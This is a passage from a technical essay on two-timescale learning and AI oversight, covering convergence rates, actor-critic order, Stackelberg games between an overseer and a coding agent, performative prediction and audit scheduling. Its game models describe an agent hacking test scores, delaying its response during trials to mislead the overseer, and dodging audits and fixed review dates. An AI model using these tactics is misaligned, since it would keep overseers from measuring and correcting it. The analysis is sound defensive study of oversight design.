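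Konda and Tsitsiklis describe the long run without saying when it begins. Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound for a finite number of updates, again for linear systems. Their version of the algorithm pulls both variables back inside a fixed region at updates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the overseer's steps are n^(−u) and the agent's n^(−v), with v less than u and u less than 1, the error is with high probability at most a constant times the larger of

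n^(−v/2) and n^(−(u−v))

apart from a logarithmic factor. The first term comes from noise in the agent's behaviour. The second comes from the settled response moving while the agent tracks it. Shrinking the agent's steps faster reduces the noise but makes the tracking worse. The best compromise has u close to 1 and v close to 2/3, which gives an error of about n^(−1/3).

In 2020, Doan obtained the equivalent rate for nonlinear systems, a mean squared error of order n^(−2/3) after n updates, which corresponds to a typical error of order n^(−1/3). The result assumes that each learner's pull towards equilibrium grows at least in proportion to its distance from equilibrium. A single learner can achieve an error of order n^(−1/2). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates at that rate and 1,000 times as many at n^(−1/3).

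Later results mostly closed this gap. Doan (2024), in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, reached 1/k by having each side average its noisy readings before acting on them. All the steps are proportional to 1/k, so the speed ratio stays fixed. Doan credits Han, Li and Zhang with reaching 1/k without the averaging, but only where the settled response changes smoothly with the settings. This excludes responses with a sharp corner, where the agent abruptly switches between ways of adapting.

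*Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Haque, Khodadadian and Maguluri, 2024) treats linear systems in which successive readings are correlated, as they would be if one customer sent an agent a run of similar tasks. It shows that the error after k steps shrinks as 1/k, and it gives the exact leading constant. That constant doesn't depend on the agent's step-size schedule, but the remaining error does, and the paper's bound on that remaining error is tightest when the agent's steps shrink roughly as k^(−0.75).

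| Result | Systems covered | Mean squared error falls as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | linear, in the long run | 1/k (overseer) |
| Dalal and colleagues | linear, with variables pulled back periodically | about k^(−2/3), with high probability |
| Doan, 2020 | nonlinear | k^(−2/3) |
| Doan, 2024 | nonlinear, with averaged readings | 1/k |
| Haque and colleagues | linear, with correlated readings | 1/k (overseer), exact constant |
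| Vidyasagar | nonlinear, with suitable Lyapunov functions | k^(−η) for any η below 1 |

Averaging can also come at the end. *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* (2006) showed that the running averages of both variables converge at the best rate, with errors of order n^(−1/2) after n steps.

### What separation costs, and when to drop it

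In the long run, separation need not make the overseer less accurate. Konda and Tsitsiklis compared one-speed and two-speed linear algorithms, with each one's corrections scaled optimally, and found that the lowest achievable error for the slow variable was the same. However, the agent's behaviour stays noisier than it would with smaller steps.

The early phase is harder to get right. Konda and Tsitsiklis warn that the fast side can oscillate if its steps are large, and that a large ratio between the slow and fast steps can prolong the transient. Beyond that, they found it hard to say which schedules are best.

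Separation is unnecessary if the combined system is stable when both sides run at the same speed. One can then treat the pair as a single learner with one step size. The strictness model meets this condition because it settles at any speed ratio. Doan's 2024 paper gives an example that fails it, with two variables on each side. The fast side settles if the slow side stays fixed, and the reduced model also settles, but at equal speeds the combined system has a component that grows exponentially.

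With Doan's matrices, the pair becomes stable once the slow side runs at less than about 7% of the fast side's speed. Under the schedule of 1/n and n^(−0.6), the ratio falls below that level after about 750 updates. Until then the system tends to move away from rest, so a proof that assumes boundedness ignores a real danger.

### Steps that stop shrinking

A 1/n step-size schedule suits a problem that stays the same. After N updates, a learner on this schedule needs another 1.7N to close 63% of a new gap. An overseer that has done a million audits would need 1.7 million more to adjust that much to a new version of the agent. Systems in use have to follow changes like this, so their step size must stay above some floor.

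But constant steps never average the noise away completely. Suppose the agent uses a constant step p while the overseer's settings are fixed. It forgets its starting point geometrically, by a factor of 1 − p per update. Each update also brings in fresh noise, and the behaviour ends up scattered around h(s) with variance

p·σ² / (2 − p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the feedback. With p = 0.01 and σ = 10 points, the agent settles in a few hundred updates and then stays within about 0.7 points of h(s) most of the time. Halving p reduces the scatter to 0.5 points but doubles the agent's time constant from 100 updates to 200.

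According to Haque and colleagues, recent work on linear two-speed systems with constant steps also found geometric convergence with a bias and a variance that do not vanish. In the strictness model with small steps, the overseer's settings have a variance of about q(σ_o² + σ_a²)/(2c), where σ_o and σ_a are the standard deviations of the noise on the overseer's and agent's sides. With c = 1, q = 0.001 and both standard deviations at 10, the settings scatter by about 0.3 units, while the agent still scatters by 0.7 points around its settled response. Each side's scatter depends mainly on its own step size, so slowing the overseer makes its settings steadier but does little to reduce the agent's scatter.

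A curved response causes the bias, much as it did for the overseer that tightened after bad days but never relaxed after good ones, except that here the variation comes from noise instead of a regular cycle. Suppose the overseer responds to an excess a with a + 0.1a² instead of a, so it reacts more than proportionally to large excesses. The mean then settles about 0.05 points below the tolerated level with p = 0.01, and about 0.56 points below with p = 0.1. Averaging the overseer's settings over a long period removes their scatter but not this shift, which shrinks only if the agent takes smaller steps.

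Constant steps also fix the ratio q/p, so the threshold ε* matters again. In Doan's four-variable example, constant steps with a ratio of 0.1 would be unstable no matter how small both steps were.

### Actor–critic learning

In actor-critic methods, which are standard in reinforcement learning, one component evaluates another while both learn. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates the value of each situation, which is the total future reward the policy can expect from there, discounted by a factor γ per step.

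Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction that the critic values at 10. It takes a shortcut, receives a reward of 1 and arrives somewhere the critic values at 12. With γ = 0.9, the outcome is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which is 1.8 more than the critic's estimate. The critic raises its estimate for the junction by a fraction of this difference, and the actor makes the shortcut more likely by an amount that also depends on it.

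The critic usually takes the larger steps. The 1.8 is useful only if the 10 describes the robot's current behavior. If the policy changes faster than the critic can follow, the actor compares new actions with the reward an older policy would have received. Vidyasagar cites actor–critic methods as a case where the combined equations are unstable at equal speeds but stable when one side is fast enough.

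This arrangement imitates policy iteration, a classical procedure that fully evaluates a policy, improves it, and repeats. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) gave the first finite-time guarantee for the version where both components update at every iteration. Earlier guarantees covered a decoupled version, which the paper describes as less practical and less efficient.

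In two-timescale actor-critic learning, the critic learns faster than the actor whose policy it evaluates, whereas in most AI oversight the evaluator is slower. The critic can be faster because it only measures how well the policy performs. It doesn't set the reward, and its estimates affect the actor only through the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted one.

### Reversing the speeds

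*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) swapped the step sizes so that the critic learns more slowly than the actor. The critic's estimates barely change while the actor finds the action that looks best under them. The critic then moves towards the value of that action. This imitates value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each estimate with the value of the best action available under the current estimates.

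Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that the reversed algorithm converges as close to the optimum as desired if the policy can come close enough to always choosing a single action. The proof covers critics that store a separate number for every situation. The team then compared the two orders on simulated grids, averaging five runs of 100 million steps for each order. The value error in the table is the distance between the critic's estimates and the values under the best possible policy.

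| Setting | Value error, fast critic | Value error, slow critic | Average reward, fast critic | Average reward, slow critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 situations, first step schedule | 79.3 | 17.6 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 situations, second schedule | 41.3 | 41.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| 1,000 situations, third schedule | 80.9 | 21.9 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 10,000 situations | 370.1 | 155.5 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
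| 10,000 situations, neural-network critic | 8,028.8 | 7,899.7 | 77.3 | 76.9 |

The slow critic's error was much lower in three of these settings and about the same in the other two. Rewards and computing times were nearly equal throughout, and Bhatnagar and colleagues concluded that neither order was clearly better. A follow-up, *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024), proved that the reversed order needs fewer samples than the usual one when the critic uses a linear approximation. The reversed algorithm trained in about half the time in two of the follow-up's three test environments.

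Either order can therefore lead to a good policy, but the critic's estimates mean different things during learning. A fast critic estimates the value of the current policy, while a slow critic's estimates move toward the value of the best policy and, before the actor and critic settle, may not describe any policy the agent has followed. The value errors in the table don't test this difference, because they compare the critic with the best policy instead of the current one.

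Actor-critic learning works whether the actor or the critic learns faster, partly because both learn from the same reward and that reward defines success. An AI overseer rarely has this advantage. If the agent trains on a proxy reward that omits something important, the convergence theorems still apply, but they guarantee only that the two learners converge to a joint equilibrium.

### An overseer that measures and steers

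One way to get the benefits of both orders is to split the overseer into a fast part that measures and a slow part that steers. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use this arrangement for problems in which an outer learner adjusts the reward that a policy trains on. The critic changes fastest, then the policy, then the reward. In one test, the outer learner chooses where to place a goal on a grid while the policy learns to reach it.

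The convergence guarantee for this algorithm is weak. After k iterations, the squared slope of the outer objective, which is zero at a stationary point, is at most of order k^(−1/10), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing that bound tenfold takes ten billion times as many iterations. If the bonus for randomness in the policy is held fixed, the rate improves to k^(−1/3) and the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as many iterations, but the algorithm solves a slightly different problem. These are worst-case bounds, and in the experiments the algorithm reached better solutions than comparable methods.

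The strictness model shows how far apart measuring and steering should be. Suppose the overseer keeps a running average m of the agent's excess, with time constant τ_m, and adjusts strictness according to m instead of the latest reading. If the agent is much faster than both, the equations become

τ_m dm/dt = d − c·s − m

τ_o ds/dt = m

These are the original equations with the average in place of the agent, so strictness now overshoots if τ_o is less than 4cτ_m. With c = 1 and τ_o = 30 days, the average can have a time constant of up to about a week without causing overshoot. With a 90-day average, the loop would oscillate with a period of about 340 days, and each swing would be 39% as large as the opposite swing before it.

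A five-day average fits within the limit and is reasonably precise. If the overseer audits 100 tasks a day, each with a standard deviation of 14 points, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. It also shows how the agent has behaved over the past week or so. The strictness setting can't show this because it adds up every excess since oversight began.

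## Update speed decides who leads

By the two-timescale theorem, a slow overseer's settings converge to the resting point of the reduced model. That point depends on how the overseer chooses its corrections, especially whether it accounts for the agent's response.

Game theorists study this question with Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees that choice and responds with whatever is best for itself. The leader can therefore choose with that response in mind. When two players learn at very different speeds, the slower one can lead because its choices stay in place long enough for the faster one to respond.

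### One game, three outcomes

Suppose an automated test score is part of a coding agent's reward. The overseer sets the weight θ on that score. The agent chooses an amount m of reward hacking, for example by writing code that recognises the tests. Each side wants to make its own loss small:

overseer's loss = (θ − 1)²/2 + θm

agent's loss = m²/2 − θm

Without hacking, the overseer would choose a weight of θ = 1 on the score. When the agent hacks the score by an amount m, the overseer loses θm. The agent gains θm but spends m²/2 in effort, so if the weight is fixed, the agent settles at m = θ.

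If the overseer leads, it substitutes m = θ into its loss, which becomes (θ − 1)²/2 + θ² and is smallest at θ = 1/3. If the agent leads, it expects the overseer to respond with θ = 1 − m, so the agent's loss is 3m²/2 − m, which is smallest at m = 1/3. If each side responds only to the other's current choice, they settle where m = θ and θ = 1 − m both hold. This point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

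| Outcome | Weight θ | Hacking m | Overseer's loss | Agent's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer leads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 | −0.056 |
| Agent leads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.278 | −0.167 |
| Neither leads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

Both sides do best when the agent leads. The agent hacks equally often whichever side leads, but for different reasons. When the overseer leads, the low weight means the agent gains nothing by hacking more. When the agent leads, it holds back because it expects the overseer to cut the weight if it hacks more. The overseer can then safely set the weight at 2/3.

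### Leading means anticipating the response

Zrnic and colleagues proved a general version of this for a decision-maker (the overseer) and a population of agents who adapt to its model. They divide time into epochs, in each of which the slower side updates once and the faster side then makes a fixed number of updates, such as 200. With enough fast updates per epoch, a slower decision-maker's average loss approaches the loss at the equilibrium where it leads. If the decision-maker is faster, both sides' average losses approach those at the equilibrium where the agents lead.

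The decision-maker doesn't need to know the agents' objectives. In each epoch it shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits for the agents to respond, and uses the resulting loss to estimate which way to move. In the game, an overseer at θ = 1/2 that didn't wait would see no reason to change, because weights of 0.45 and 0.55 both give a loss of 0.376 before the agent responds. After the agent responds, the losses are 0.354 and 0.404, so the lower weight is better.

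A slow overseer that judges each change by the agent's current behaviour therefore ends up at 1/2, its worst outcome of the three. A slow overseer can lead only if it also measures or predicts how the agent will respond.

Learning by trial is slow. In the theorem, the decision-maker's average excess loss over T epochs shrinks as T^(−1/4), so reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many epochs. The epochs can have a fixed length if the agents improve by gradient descent and start each epoch from where they ended the last. If the largest curvature of the agents' loss is ten times the curvature that guarantees their progress, and each update removes 5% of their remaining excess loss, the formula requires 45 updates per epoch. A fixed length is not enough if the agents start afresh in every epoch.

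### When the overseer gains by following

Zrnic and colleagues found that the decision-maker and the agents can both prefer the agents to lead in two standard prediction problems. The first is linear regression, where the decision-maker predicts an outcome from the features of people, the agents, who can shift those features by up to a distance B to raise their predictions. Suppose the features' true effect has size 1 and B is 2. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2. The decision-maker's loss is then 0.4 above the unavoidable noise, and people raise their average prediction by 0.4. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because shifting further would make the decision-maker discount the features more. The decision-maker's excess loss falls to 0.25, and people's average gain rises to 0.5. When B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

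The second problem is logistic regression, which sorts cases into two classes. Only agents whose true label is negative can shift their features, and the shift doesn't change the label. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side is worse off when the agents lead, whatever the original data look like.

They then simulated the logistic case with 100 data points, 50,000 epochs and 200 fast updates per epoch. With B = 2 and 10% or 50% of the labels positive, both sides did clearly better when the agents led. The two equilibria coincided when 90% of the labels were positive, and whenever B was 1. In a second set of runs, with two features and 100 fast updates per epoch, agents could shift any distance but incurred a penalty for shifting. Both sides again preferred the agents to lead when the penalty was small. The difference disappeared when the penalty was 20 times larger and 90% of the labels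 were positive.

These results don't carry over to every kind of oversight. Suppose θ is now the amount of auditing, m is the amount of rule-breaking, and the overseer's loss is θ²/2 + m. The agent's loss is m²/2 − (1 − θ)m, so it settles at m = 1 − θ. An overseer that leads chooses θ = 1, the agent breaks no rules, and the overseer loses only the 0.5 from auditing. An overseer that follows never audits, because auditing can't undo violations that have already happened. The agent then chooses m = 1, and the overseer loses 1. The overseer has to lead here because deterrence requires it to commit to audits that it would not find worthwhile case by case.

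The gain from following also depends on the agent looking ahead. In the test-score game, an agent leading at m = 1/3 could raise its hacking to 2/3 and gain 0.056 per unit of time until the overseer reacted by cutting the weight to 1/3. Even if the agent then immediately returned to m = 1/3, it would be 0.111 per unit of time worse off than before it raised its hacking, until the overseer restored the weight. If the overseer takes as long to restore the weight as to cut it, the agent loses twice what it gained.

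Spammers who expect to still be operating next month have a reason to think this way, but a language model trained against the current reward model does not, because its training rewards only the current score. If the overseer retrains quickly against such an agent, the pair settles at θ = 1/2. The overseer would do better to lead, which would lower its loss to 0.333.

### Retraining against an agent that has settled

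Many overseers collect recent data, fit the best rule to it, deploy the rule and repeat, without exploring how the agent will respond. In the test-score game, if the agent settles between updates, the overseer observes m = θ and retrains to 1 − θ. A weight of 1 leads to full hacking, so the overseer sets the next weight to 0. The hacking then stops, and the overseer restores the weight to 1. The weight keeps flipping between θ and 1 − θ unless it starts at exactly 1/2. When it flips between 1 and 0, the overseer's average loss is 0.75, twice what it would be if the weight stayed at 1/2.

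The flipping stops if the overseer moves only part of the way to the retrained weight each time. If it moves a quarter of the way, the weights run 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on towards 1/2. Any fraction below one converges. Retraining on all the data collected so far has a similar effect, because old data dilute the latest response. The weight then goes from 1 to 0 to 1/2 and stays there.

The longer the overseer waits between full corrections, the more slowly the swings in the agent's behaviour die out. If the overseer waits one of the agent's time constants before fully retraining, the agent has only partly responded, and each swing is 26% as large as the one before. If it waits three time constants, each swing is 90% as large. A slow schedule steadies this loop only if the corrections are also small.

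Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general condition for full retraining to converge. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts, as when a bank charges a loan applicant more because it expects a default and thereby makes the default more likely. The condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity S limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
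- The curvature γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model or with the data.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most Sβ/γ. If S is less than γ/β, this factor is below one and retraining converges to a single resting point. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates this result.

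The test-score game has S = β = γ = 1, so it lies on the boundary. If hacking took the agent twice as much effort, its response would be m = θ/2, and each retraining would halve the distance to a resting point at θ = 2/3. If hacking took half as much effort, the distance would double each time, until the weight swung between the ends of its allowed range.

### Stable is different from optimal

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we account for its influence on the data. In the test-score game, the stable weight is 1/2 and the optimal weight is 1/3. When the data come from agents who respond strategically, a leader would choose the optimal model.

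If the loss has enough curvature, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2LS/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The bound is useful only when the response is weak. In the test-score game with weights between 0 and 1, the bound is 2, which is larger than the whole range, although the actual distance is 1/6.

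A stable rule can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), constructed problems in which retraining converges to the only stable point, and that point has the highest loss of any model. Suppose an overseer rewards documentation with weight θ. This adds θ²/2 to its loss, and the amount z of documentation the agent writes subtracts θz. For any given z, the overseer's best weight is θ = z, but the agent writes only z = 0.75θ, so each retraining cuts the weight by a quarter. Both the weight and the documentation shrink toward zero. When the agent's response is included, the overseer's loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. The overseer approaches the worst weight even though each retraining picks the best weight for the current data, and zero is the best weight for the final data.

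### Greedy and lazy deployment

When data is noisy, an overseer has to decide how much to learn before deploying a change. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules. Under greedy deployment, the learner deploys its model after each update on a single data point. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data from the deployed model before releasing the next one. The number of updates between deployments k and k + 1 grows as k^α, where the learner chooses α.

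Both schedules converge to the stable model when S is below γ/β. To cut the squared error to a hundredth, greedy deployment needs about 100 times as many deployments and data points. Lazy deployment with α = 2 needs only about 10 times as many deployments, but roughly 1,000 times as much data. Lazy deployment therefore suits an overseer who can collect data easily but whose every rule change disrupts the people or systems that must adapt to it.

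The better schedule also depends on how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. Greedy deployment's progress depends on γ − Sβ, which approaches zero as the sensitivity S nears the threshold. Lazy deployment fits each new model to data from a fixed distribution, so the sensitivity doesn't slow the fitting.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this by estimating an average that rises with the published estimate. Greedy deployment did better when the response was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. They found the same pattern in a simulated credit-scoring system with 18,357 records, where applicants adjusted their features. Greedy deployment did better at a sensitivity of 0.001. At a sensitivity of 100, far above the threshold of about 0.01, lazy deployment did much better, and it improved further when the gaps between deployments grew faster.

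The test-score game shows a limit to this advice. Lazy deployment approximates full retraining, which oscillates forever in that game, while small greedy steps converge. This is because the agent's response pushes in a different direction than in the averaging task. In the averaging task, a higher estimate raises the data, which pushes the next estimate higher still. Above the threshold, the estimate keeps growing however small the steps are. In the game, a higher weight produces more hacking, which pushes the next weight lower, so small enough steps converge at any sensitivity. An overseer choosing a schedule therefore needs to know both the direction and the strength of the agent's response.

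These results assume that the data depend only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This means the agent always settles into the same response before the overseer observes it. The assumption fails if the agent has two possible settled responses or is still adapting.

### When no single rule is stable

Many overseers act on thresholds, which can prevent retraining from converging. Suppose an overseer forecasts the probability that an agent's action will fail, and adds safeguards whenever the forecast is above 50%. The action always fails without safeguards and never fails with them. If the forecast is 100%, the overseer adds safeguards and the action succeeds, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0%. The overseer then stops adding safeguards, the action fails, and retraining raises the forecast back to 100%.

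Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this by letting the learner choose at random among the models it has produced. They proved that if a learning algorithm has no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then an equal mixture of its models becomes stable. No fixed model would then have a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture generates. The result holds regardless of how the data respond to the model. By contrast, finding a single stable model above the sensitivity threshold can be computationally intractable.

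In the forecasting example, a stable mixture has equal shares of forecasts just above and just below 50%. The average squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast does better on those outcomes. But half the actions still fail. A constant forecast of 51% would prevent every failure, with a squared error of 0.26. The mixture is stable for the overseer's training loss, which measures forecasting errors rather than failures.

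### Learning to lead with gradients

An overseer that knows how the agent will respond can calculate the leader's choice instead of finding it by trial. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, developed a method in which the leader learns more slowly than the follower and descends the total slope of its loss:

total slope = direct effect of θ + (effect of m) × (change in m per unit of θ)

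In the test-score game, the direct effect of θ on the overseer's loss is θ − 1 + m. The effect of m on that loss is θ, and m changes one for one with θ, so the indirect effect is θ. Once the agent settles at m = θ, the total slope is 3θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 1/3. The direct effect alone is 2θ − 1, which is zero at θ = 1/2.

Fiez and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process is attracted only to equilibria in which the leader leads. In other games it can also settle at other points. In their tests on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to detect it, the leader's update removed the cycling that often occurs when both networks follow their direct slopes. But to use this update, the leader must know how the follower's best choice shifts in response to its own, and an overseer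 rarely knows this about an agent.

*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the second term because it takes a lot of computation. The paper splits a single learner into a slow part that estimates the value of actions and a fast part that turns raw observations into useful features. This made the learner learn faster and perform better at the end of training on several benchmarks. In the test-score game, though, leaving out the second term would bring a slow overseer to 1/2. The speed difference lets the fast side keep up, but the slow side still ignores its own influence on the fast side.

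The missing term vanishes in a zero-sum game because, once the follower has settled, a small change in its choice has no effect on its own loss and therefore none on the leader's. A player in such a game can therefore lead just by being slower. In the test-score game, the overseer and agent share some interests (neither benefits from wasted effort), so the term matters.

### Leader and follower policies for preferences

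Several recent methods apply this structure to training language models on human preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains one policy to answer a prompt and another to improve on that answer. The first policy leads, and learns to write answers that are hard to improve on. A fixed preference model judges the result by predicting which of the two answers people would prefer. The objective is zero-sum, so each policy can follow its direct slope.

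In a test on a small language model, the best of three speed ratios had the follower learning five times as fast as the leader. The preference model favoured the leader's answers over the original model's 73% of the time, and the follower's 80%. It preferred the follower's revision to the leader's answer in 60.5% of comparisons. In a larger model, however, the follower was worse at following checkable instructions. Training raised the leader's accuracy from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower reached only 61.9%. Pásztor and colleagues name reliance on a representative preference model as a main limitation, and changing how fast either policy learns cannot correct for a bad preference model.

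A fast follower can instead look for mistakes in the preference model. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate data. The follower is trained to find answers on which the five disagree, and the slower leader is trained to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. For small problems with exact updates, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step if the follower's effective step (its step size times the strength of the pull towards its original behaviour) is larger than the leader's and at most 1. With language models, training was often unstable until the team started both policies at equal speeds and gradually raised the ratio of the follower's speed to the leader's.

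Disagreement among the preference models was a useful warning sign. Their average verdict was right in 92.0% of the comparisons where they disagreed least and 59.4% of those where they disagreed most. Formenti and colleagues flagged comparisons with more disagreement than 90% of those from the untrained policies, and used a language model to decide what counted as a mistake. Flagged mistakes made up 9.6% of the trained policies' comparisons and 4.4% of the untrained ones'. The overall mistake rate fell from 34.3% before training to 19.4% after, but the search made the mistakes easier to find. The team has yet to show that correcting them makes the preference model more reliable.

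*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses the fast follower only to estimate a statistical bias. It trains policies to avoid rare bad outcomes as well as do well on average, and small samples give biased estimates of such risks. The follower tracks this bias so that the slower policy can correct for it, which leaves only ordinary sampling noise. The fast running average in the split overseer has a similar role, supplying an estimate that guides the slower part.

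### An agent that chooses its own speed

So far the agent's speed has been fixed, but some agents can choose it. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this creates a second game over who leads. If both sides want to lead, each may slow down to make the other respond, possibly until they stop interacting.

The test-score game avoids this. Suppose each side can update quickly or slowly, and they reach the Nash equilibrium when their speeds are equal. The table gives the overseer's loss first and the agent's second.

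| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast overseer | 0.375, −0.125 | 0.278, −0.167 |
| Slow overseer | 0.333, −0.056 | 0.375, −0.125 |

The agent does better by being slow, whatever the overseer does. The overseer's best reply is to be fast, so the agent leads and both get their preferred outcome. In the auditing game, however, the overseer's loss is 0.5 if it leads and 1 otherwise, and the agent does better when the overseer doesn't lead. An agent that can commit to ignoring the overseer's audit plans therefore escapes deterrence.

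People sometimes time their actions to exploit fast algorithms. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back once fares had risen. A language model in training has less control over timing, because the developer sets its step size and the number of updates between changes to the reward. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could have more, since it can decide when to act on what it has learned.

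Such an agent could also mislead an overseer that is trying to lead. The overseer has to judge when the agent has finished responding to a trial change. If it decides this when the agent has made only half of its eventual response, it underestimates the effect of its own weight and settles at θ = 0.4 instead of 1/3. If the agent doesn't respond at all during trials, the overseer settles at 1/2. The delay lowers the agent's loss from −0.056 to −0.080 in the first case and −0.125 in the second, and raises the overseer's from 0.333 to 0.340 and 0.375. To detect this, the overseer can leave some changes in place for much longer than seems necessary and check whether the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

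## What a slow overseer can still measure

To lead, an overseer has to measure how the agent responds, but a slow overseer observes it only occasionally. The agent's behaviour may cycle, drift or jump between reviews, and with only a few readings, the overseer can mistake one of these patterns for another.

### Aliasing

Suppose again that a coding agent's rate of skipped tests swings between 1% and 3% every two days. An overseer who checks the rate at the same hour every second day always sees the same point in the cycle, so the readings stay at 3% if the checks fall on the peak and at 1% if they fall on the trough. If the overseer steers the readings to the tolerated 2%, the loop is stable in both cases, but the mean rate settles at 1% when the checks fall on the peak and at 3% when they fall on the trough.

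If the overseer checks every 50 hours instead, each check falls two hours later in the 48-hour cycle. The readings then rise and fall over 50 days, although nothing about the agent changes on that timescale.

Readings taken at regular intervals show a cycle correctly only if the cycle lasts more than twice the interval. Faster cycles look slower than they are, or constant, an effect engineers call aliasing. The apparent frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling frequency.

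Language models may have such rhythms. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The scores had no long-term trend, but rhythms with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days accounted for about 20% of their variance. One rhythm had a period of 21 hours, or 1.14 cycles a day. A tester who sampled once a day would see it as 0.14 cycles a day and mistake it for a weekly rhythm.

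Some of these rhythms may not be real. Six of the 88 frequencies passed a significance test, but about four would pass by chance. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computation when their servers are busy, but did not test this.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 100 everyday tests on 16 models at 2 a.m., daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. Because every run happens at the same hour, a 24-hour rhythm in performance would appear as a constant error. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores changed enough from day to day to alter the models' rankings. With one run a day, it is hard to tell whether such changes come from chance or from a faster rhythm.

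### Random review times

An overseer who checks at random times samples every part of the cycle equally often. In the two-day example, this replaces the fixed schedule's constant error of up to one point with extra scatter in each reading, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Averaging 50 random readings reduces the scatter to 0.1 points, but averaging doesn't reduce the constant error.

Srivastava and Sengupta (2010) explain in *Effect of inter-sample spacing constraint on spectrum estimation with irregular sampling* that an observer with enough readings can recover any pattern of variation, even at a low average rate, if a check is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one. This works because some random checks fall very close together. They prove that if the observer must leave a minimum gap between checks, some fast patterns become indistinguishable. With limited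 data, random timing also leaves some error, which *A Survey of Wideband Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2020) describes as the false signal smeared into a mostly harmless background.

Random timing also makes reviews harder to prepare for, which matters if the agent could otherwise predict them, for example from notes on past reviews. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays for each inspection of a firm whose quality changes at random but improves with effort. Fixed dates encourage "window dressing", in which the firm works hard before an inspection and slackens afterwards. Inspecting at random, with the same probability at every moment, is the cheapest way to sustain effort.

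But if the regulator mainly wants information, fixed intervals are better, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. When both aims matter, the regulator does best to leave each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspect some firms immediately and the rest at random times. Quality has no regular rhythm in this model, so fixed dates can't cause aliasing. An overseer who suspects that quality does have a rhythm has more reason to randomise.

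### What averages hide

Another way to avoid aliasing is to average the agent's complete logs between reviews, so that full cycles cancel. But averages hide rare events. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and deletes a customer's data in one task out of 10,000, or about three times a month. An overseer who audits 100 tasks a day has a 26% chance of finding at least one deletion in a month. If 3,000 audits find none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. For events this rare and severe, the overseer needs an automatic check on every task.

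Averages also dilute problems that affect only one kind of work. Suppose database changes make up 5% of tasks, and the agent starts skipping tests on 12% of them instead of 2%. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, about one standard deviation of the split overseer's five-day average. A separate five-day average for database tasks is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, but it rises by 10 points.

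*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated declines in the quality of a language model's answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in one topic when it ran resource-intensive checks on 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, while a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of those rates.

### Tracking a drifting agent

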